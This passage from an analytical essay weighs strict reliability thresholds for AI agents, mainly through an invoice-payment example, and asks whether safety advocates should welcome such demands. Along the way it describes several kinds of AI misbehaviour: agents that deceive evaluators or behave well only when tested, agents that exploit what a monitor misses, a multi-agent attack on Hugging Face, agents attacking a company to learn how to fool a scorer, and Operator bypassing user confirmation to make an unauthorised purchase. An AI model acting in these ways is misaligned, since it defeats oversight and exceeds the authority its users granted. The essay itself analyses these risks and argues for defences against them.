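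The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures only a share of error, so an extremely capable AI with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent and still be able to pursue goals that harm people. The post also argues that the results on model size tend to contradict the paper's emphasis, and that the paper assumes models don't deceive their evaluators. A member of the paper's team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing term and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

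Under this measure, rare misconduct also counts as almost entirely incoherent, even when it is deliberate. If each run is scored 1 when the agent breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't, an agent that breaks the rule in a share *p* of its runs on the same task has an average squared error of *p*, a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*, so an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs would have an error-incoherence of 99%. The paper mainly uses a different formula for multiple-choice questions, but its coding results rely on squared error of this kind.

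One answer to the objection about deception is that a deceptive agent should show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only if the researchers measure the runs in which the agent pursues that outcome. If the agent behaves well in every measured run, its deception adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample to the strongest version of the incoherence argument. Hundreds of agents worked together for days, assigned each other tasks and sometimes risked failing their own task to help the group. They broke in even though they also duplicated work and got into conflicts. Hägele and colleagues had allowed for something like this. They believed the goals in their own tasks were well specified, but warned that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models become more capable.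 Agents that attack another company to learn how to fool a scorer may be an example, although nobody outside OpenAI has established how their training contributed.

An ordinary error rate may capture most failures in long tasks, but it is a poor measure of total harm if the few it misses are deliberate and much more damaging.

### What to add to a reliability threshold

A test provides evidence about misalignment only if aligned and misaligned agents would get different results. The simplest addition to a reliability threshold is a separate limit on scope violations. A company would count every action that exceeds the agent's authority as a failure, even if the agent paid the invoice correctly. A low rate of ordinary mistakes would not compensate for these violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate from their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

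The trials should also include tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules, such as processing an invoice without a matching order. Suppose 2% of the company's invoices have no matching order, and the agent breaks a rule on a tenth of those. It then breaks a rule on one invoice in 500 overall, so it has about a 14% chance of processing 1,000 randomly chosen invoices without a violation. If the company instead tests it on 50 invoices that all lack a matching order, that chance is only about 0.5%. A much shorter test can therefore be more informative about scope if it includes situations that give agents a reason to break rules.

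Even a good scope test can't identify an agent that behaves well only under test, so the company also needs to monitor the agent in use. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the agent is misaligned, and that a misaligned agent would pass every test but break rules in 1% of real payments. Passing the tests leaves that probability at 10%. If a monitor catches a fifth of violations and raises no false alarms, a misaligned agent has about a 14% chance of making 1,000 payments without being caught, so 1,000 payments without an alarm would lower the probability of misalignment to about 1.5%.

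The drawback is that the company learns from real violations. The monitor has an even chance of raising an alarm within about 350 payments, by which time the agent will have broken the rules three or four times. That may be acceptable if the company can recover the money, but the monitor has to check any action that could ruin the company before it takes effect. Monitoring also loses much of its value if the agent can recognise what the monitor misses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything the model does in a task, including its written reasoning, as well as an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

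Evidence about an agent's aims is the hardest to collect. Asking the agent isn't enough. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questionnaires don't show how safe it is as an agent. Scenarios in which good behaviour has a downside for the model are more revealing. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models in 904 scenarios and recommends situations where, for example, honesty risks embarrassment or deferring to a person means abandoning a goal. An invoice agent could have to choose between admitting that it paid the wrong supplier and closing the task with a clean record. These scenarios still test only behaviour, so an agent that recognises them as tests could pass whatever its aims.

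Developers can investigate further by reading a model's reasoning, examining its internal activity and tracing misbehaviour back to its training. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that investigators ask whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its cause, The Decoder reports. The answers are hard to express as an error rate. Most buyers can't get them either, because they lack the deep access to a developer's internal systems that METR considers necessary to check whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors.

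## Whether advocates of AI safety should welcome strict demands

Even if a strict reliability threshold reveals little about misalignment, it may keep agents out of consequential work for longer. Advocates of AI safety, who want to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes or escaping human control, could therefore have reason to welcome demands for superhuman reliability, even when these come only from distrust of machines or an insurer's caution. The argument for welcoming them has four premises:

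1. Strict demands delay the handover of high-stakes work to agents.
2. People use the extra time to reduce the risks.
3. Meanwhile, humans keep checking what agents do.
4. Developers gain a commercial reason to make their agents dependable.

Delaying deployment only postpones the same risks if nobody uses the extra time, so the argument for welcoming a delay depends both on strict demands causing one and on people using it to reduce risk. Even if people wasted the time, human checks and more dependable agents could still reduce risk.

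The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend much of this reasoning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it before it could do the same on a larger scale. They also think that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their argument is about reliable performance, not outperforming people, so it is an inference that superhuman demands would strengthen this protection.

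### Whether the delay would be long and useful

There is good evidence that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, since complex models are hard to test for every situation they might meet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, oliviahelens accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work and that reliability lags behind capability, but thinks they understate AI's impact.

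One of their examples shows that a strict threshold can't keep out a bad system if the test is faulty. Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows yet when a prediction would help.

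The part of the demand that exceeds human reliability also explains only some of the slow deployment. By the earlier estimates, making the demand ten times stricter delays an agent by about one to five years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, mostly because organisations, habits and laws change slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

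Competition could shorten the delay. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because institutions that rely on AI would displace those that rely on people. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. In the invoice example, a company pays $0.50 per invoice if the agent works alone and $4.50, nine times as much, if a reviewer is kept.

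That comparison leaves out mistakes. If the agent gets 0.1% of invoices wrong and each mistake costs $50,000, the average cost per invoice is $50.50 without the reviewer and $14.50 with one. The careful company has lower costs as long as both companies bear their own losses. Dropping the reviewer becomes cheaper only if customers or suppliers bear more than 90% of each loss. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of industries such as meatpacking and mining, where they argue that companies raced to cut safety because other people bore the cost, and stopped once regulation made the companies bear it. Strict demands should therefore last longest where companies pay for their agents' mistakes.

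How much the delay reduces risk depends on how much safety work people do during it. Suppose every two years of safety work halves an agent's yearly risk of causing a disaster. A 13-month delay would then lower that risk by about 31% by the time the agent starts work. If nobody does the safety work, the agent starts 13 months later and is just as dangerous.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives reasons to doubt that governments would make good use of the time that slower deployment would give them. Even people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but when the essay appeared, the US federal government had taken no concrete action on these. The essay is about preventing criminals and terrorists from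 misusing AI, so applying it to reliability demands is an inference, though it seems a fair one because the same government would have to act in both cases. Companies might use the time better, because a company that wants its agent to pass a strict threshold has to start counting the agent's errors.

### What developers would improve

If customers reject unreliable agents, developers have a commercial reason to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, but Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to success.

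They contrast this with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a particular product and companies have had less reason to prevent it. An invoice agent can cause both kinds of harm. A supplier who doesn't get paid will complain, but the agent could keep choosing a needlessly expensive supplier without anyone noticing.

Strict demands mostly reward developers for reducing errors that customers can see. Suppose 10,000 payments contain ten visible errors and ten hidden ones. If a new version makes two visible errors and 18 hidden ones, the customer sees one-fifth as many errors, although the total is still 20. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues warn that developers could improve their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Companies could then use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

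A strict threshold also can't screen out agents that behave well only during testing, as the previous section explained. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and rely on other defences, such as inspecting a model's internals and protecting the systems it could damage. Safety advocates who doubt that those defences will work have less reason to be reassured by a strict threshold.

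Another objection is that work on reliability makes agents more useful, so they spread faster. Rabanser and colleagues present reliability testing as a way to speed up model development, because developers need to understand why agents fail in order to build more capable ones. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra suggested that much of agents' unreliability might come from lacking one or two abilities, namely noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from little data. An agent that gained these abilities would probably get better at most other work too. Safety advocates who want AI progress to slow down could end up supporting a demand that gives developers a reason to speed it up.

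This matters less if developers would do the work anyway. Customers will pay more for a reliable agent even if no one demands superhuman reliability, so strict demands provide only part of the incentive. Some of the work, such as restricting which files an agent can delete, makes agents safer without making them more capable. Recent models have improved more in calibration and rule-following than in consistency, so developers may be able to work on the parts of reliability that limit harm without improving the rest.

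Even an improvement that only prevents harm makes an agent easier to sell. If its error rate falls tenfold and companies respond by giving it 30 times as much work, the total number of mistakes triples. Companies also come to depend on the agent for much more, so it could do more harm if it turns out to be misaligned.

### Uses that escape the demand

Customers' demands don't limit how AI companies use their own agents internally. Cotra was most worried about a world in which AI companies use AI almost exclusively to develop more advanced AI. In that world, AI's effects would reach everyone else late and suddenly. Anthropic already rates Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development.

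Strict customers might even make this problem worse. If customers refuse to use agents until they are nearly perfect, developers have more reason to focus on using them internally, where they can tolerate more mistakes. Cotra did not claim this herself, but it can be inferred from her concern.

Narayanan thought her scenario unlikely because he believes AI has to learn many skills through use in real organisations. If he is right, customers who delay adopting AI also slow the progress of AI companies. But he said he would change his mind substantially if AI companies were rapidly deferring to AI in broad areas of their own work, including procurement and moving significant sums of money. Claude's growing role at Anthropic is some evidence of this, although only for research and development.

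Criminals can ignore reliability demands. Cotra pointed out that regulation and people's preferences constrain helpful uses of AI more than harmful ones. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. A fraudster who sends fake invoices can use an agent that fails 99 times in 100, because each failure costs him almost nothing. If a bank won't use an agent to detect these invoices until the agent is nearly perfect, the demand delays only the defender. The bank could avoid this by demanding less reliability from agents that only flag suspicious invoices, since a false alarm does little damage.

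### Approvers who take the blame

Human checks reduce risk only if the checkers can find and stop mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that requiring a person to approve every action achieves this. They expect the person will usually end up approving actions without properly checking them, or that a less safe system will outcompete the one that needs approval. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports their doubt, since fewer than one in seven testers refused the dangerous command.

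An approver who can't prevent mistakes may still have to answer for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this name to cases where people blame someone for the behaviour of an automated system which that person had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

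Suppose a clerk has to approve 1,000 of an agent's payments in an eight-hour day. She has about 29 seconds for each, but a proper check takes five minutes, so she has time for only 96. When a wrong payment goes out, the records show that she approved it.

This arrangement may suit the company because it satisfies an insurer that requires human approval, hardly slows the agent, and provides someone to blame. A strict threshold could prolong the arrangement, because the clerk has to keep approving payments until the agent passes. Elish studied accidents in older automated systems, so applying that work to reliability demands is an inference.

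The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* contrasts the promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule a machine with the more complicated way people and machines share control in practice. A company can make the promise more realistic by sending a clerk only the 80 riskiest payments a day and giving her the authority to stop them. If she still misses most of the mistakes planted to test her, the company has no basis for claiming that human review makes its agent safe. The law can help by holding the company responsible for what its agent does, as a Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada and its chatbot.

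Kulveit and colleagues give another reason to keep people involved. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thinking. By the same reasoning, a clerk who catches few errors may still be valuable because she can refuse a payment she believes is part of a fraud. She loses most of that influence, too, if she has only 29 seconds to consider each payment.

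### What waiting costs, and how it might end

Strict demands do harm when they keep out agents that already make fewer mistakes than people. RAND made this argument about self-driving cars, and it also applies to office work that affects people's lives. Suppose a public office decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and its staff get 2% of them wrong. An agent would get 1% wrong, and its error rate falls steadily, halving every year. If the office waits two years for that rate to reach 0.25%, its staff will make about 4,000 wrong decisions. The agent would have made about 1,080, so waiting adds about 2,900 mistakes.

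The office could avoid most of this harm by having the agent propose decisions and the staff check them. If the staff caught half of the agent's mistakes and introduced none of their own, about 540 wrong decisions would get through over the two years. The strict demand would then cost the office money but wouldn't make its decisions less accurate. Checking helps less if the office has too few staff and people wait months for a decision. Without an unreviewed agent, those people may get no decision at all, so even an agent that makes more mistakes than the staff could be an improvement.

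Waiting could also create a large gap between what agents can do and what companies let them do. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argued that many proposed safety measures make the world more fragile because they keep a problem away so completely that nobody builds defences against smaller versions of it, and if they fail, they fail all at once. Kapoor and Narayanan later made a similar argument against relying on restrictions on access to powerful models, which one breakthrough in cheaper training could undermine. Both arguments concern the possible spread of dangerous models, so extending them to reliability demands is again an inference.

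The gap is more likely to close suddenly if everyone sets the same threshold. Suppose 1,000 companies want to use an agent whose error rate halves every six months. If their thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 0.01%, about 25 companies will begin unsupervised use each month for 40 months. People can learn from problems at the first companies before most of the others start. If all the companies require 0.1%, they might all start in the same month.

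Differences between companies' reliability thresholds help much less if progress is sudden. Cotra thought AI's remaining weaknesses might disappear all at once, because AI companies are aiming for a fully general system more than for gradually better products. A model with an error rate 100 times lower than its predecessor's could meet every company's threshold on the day of its release.

Reliability demands are less brittle than a ban on releasing models, because agents can work under supervision until they meet the standard. A clerk who reviews an agent's payments sees its mistakes, and the company can build controls around them. Delay is more dangerous for companies that refuse to use agents at all until the agents are nearly perfect, because those companies start without that experience.

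### Alternatives to a single strict error rate

Most of these objections are to requiring a single error rate for all of an agent's work. They aren't reasons for safety advocates to want lower standards everywhere. A company can set different standards for different tasks, depending on how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it.

Suppose a company pays 11,000 routine invoices a year, on which a mistake costs $500, and 1,000 high-stakes invoices, on which a mistake costs $50,000. Its agent gets 0.1% of both kinds wrong. A clerk's review costs $4 and catches 80% of mistakes, so it prevents an average loss of $0.40 on a routine invoice and $40 on a high-stakes one. If the company requires an error rate of 0.01% for all unsupervised payments, the clerk must review every invoice, and the company wastes about $39,600 a year on reviewing the routine ones. Reviewing only the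 high-stakes invoices avoids that waste and still saves about $36,000 a year after paying for the reviews. The company then gives up fewer benefits while it waits for a more reliable agent, and the clerk can concentrate on the payments where her attention matters most.

Staged permissions let an agent take on more as it builds a record. It might begin with payments below $100 and a daily limit of $5,000, then move to larger amounts after enough audited payments. The company can then lose at most $5,000 before someone looks at the results, even if every payment is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar controls from other fields, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires and making its actions reversible. They also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for stock markets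 after the 2010 Flash Crash.

Staged permissions reduce the chance of a sudden jump in authority and let some benefits arrive early. They don't stop an agent that behaves well only to gain permissions. They can also become a formality if an agent moves up automatically after a set number of months, regardless of audit results.

Incident reporting can make the extra time more useful, because other companies can learn from a failure before they give their own agents the same authority. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies report and analyse failures as safety-critical industries do. If AI companies also had to report incidents in their internal work, outsiders would learn about uses that customers' demands don't affect. Cotra and Narayanan, who disagreed about how suddenly AI's effects might arrive, both supported more transparency about internal use. Kulveit and colleagues suggest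 tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they make. These figures could show a growing dependence on agents even in a year without incidents.

One objection to ordinary thresholds is that they reward agents for avoiding visible errors. The previous section's proposal to test separately for scope violations addresses this objection. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase, which these tests would count as a failure.

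| Alternative | Objections it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Standards scaled to stakes and reversibility | Lost benefits, delayed defences against criminals, overloaded approvers | Misaligned agents, and companies that misjudge the stakes |
| Staged permissions | Lost benefits, a gap that closes suddenly | Agents that wait until they have more authority |
| Incident reporting | Wasted time, and internal use if AI companies must report too | Failures that nobody detects |
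| Separate scope tests | Selection for few visible errors | Agents that behave well only when tested |

None of these alternatives prevents AI developers from making agents more capable to meet the standard. Safety advocates who mainly want to slow AI development would need to argue for limits on development itself, because developers can see from a reliability standard what they have to improve before they can sell more.

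The alternatives also don't address gradual disempowerment once agents work well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its users ask. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A reliability demand could slow disempowerment without interrupting that progress, by keeping improved agents from gaining more authority. But the same progress brings agents closer to the threshold, and once they pass it, the demand gives companies no further reason to keep people involved.

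Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures for this problem, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in particular areas. If a law requires a human judge to decide whether someone goes to prison, an AI doesn't qualify just by making fewer errors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries have more reason to evade a limit the more they lose by obeying it, but think they could help while people look for more robust solutions. Advocates who share their concern would have to argue about which decisions people should keep, however few mistakes agents make.
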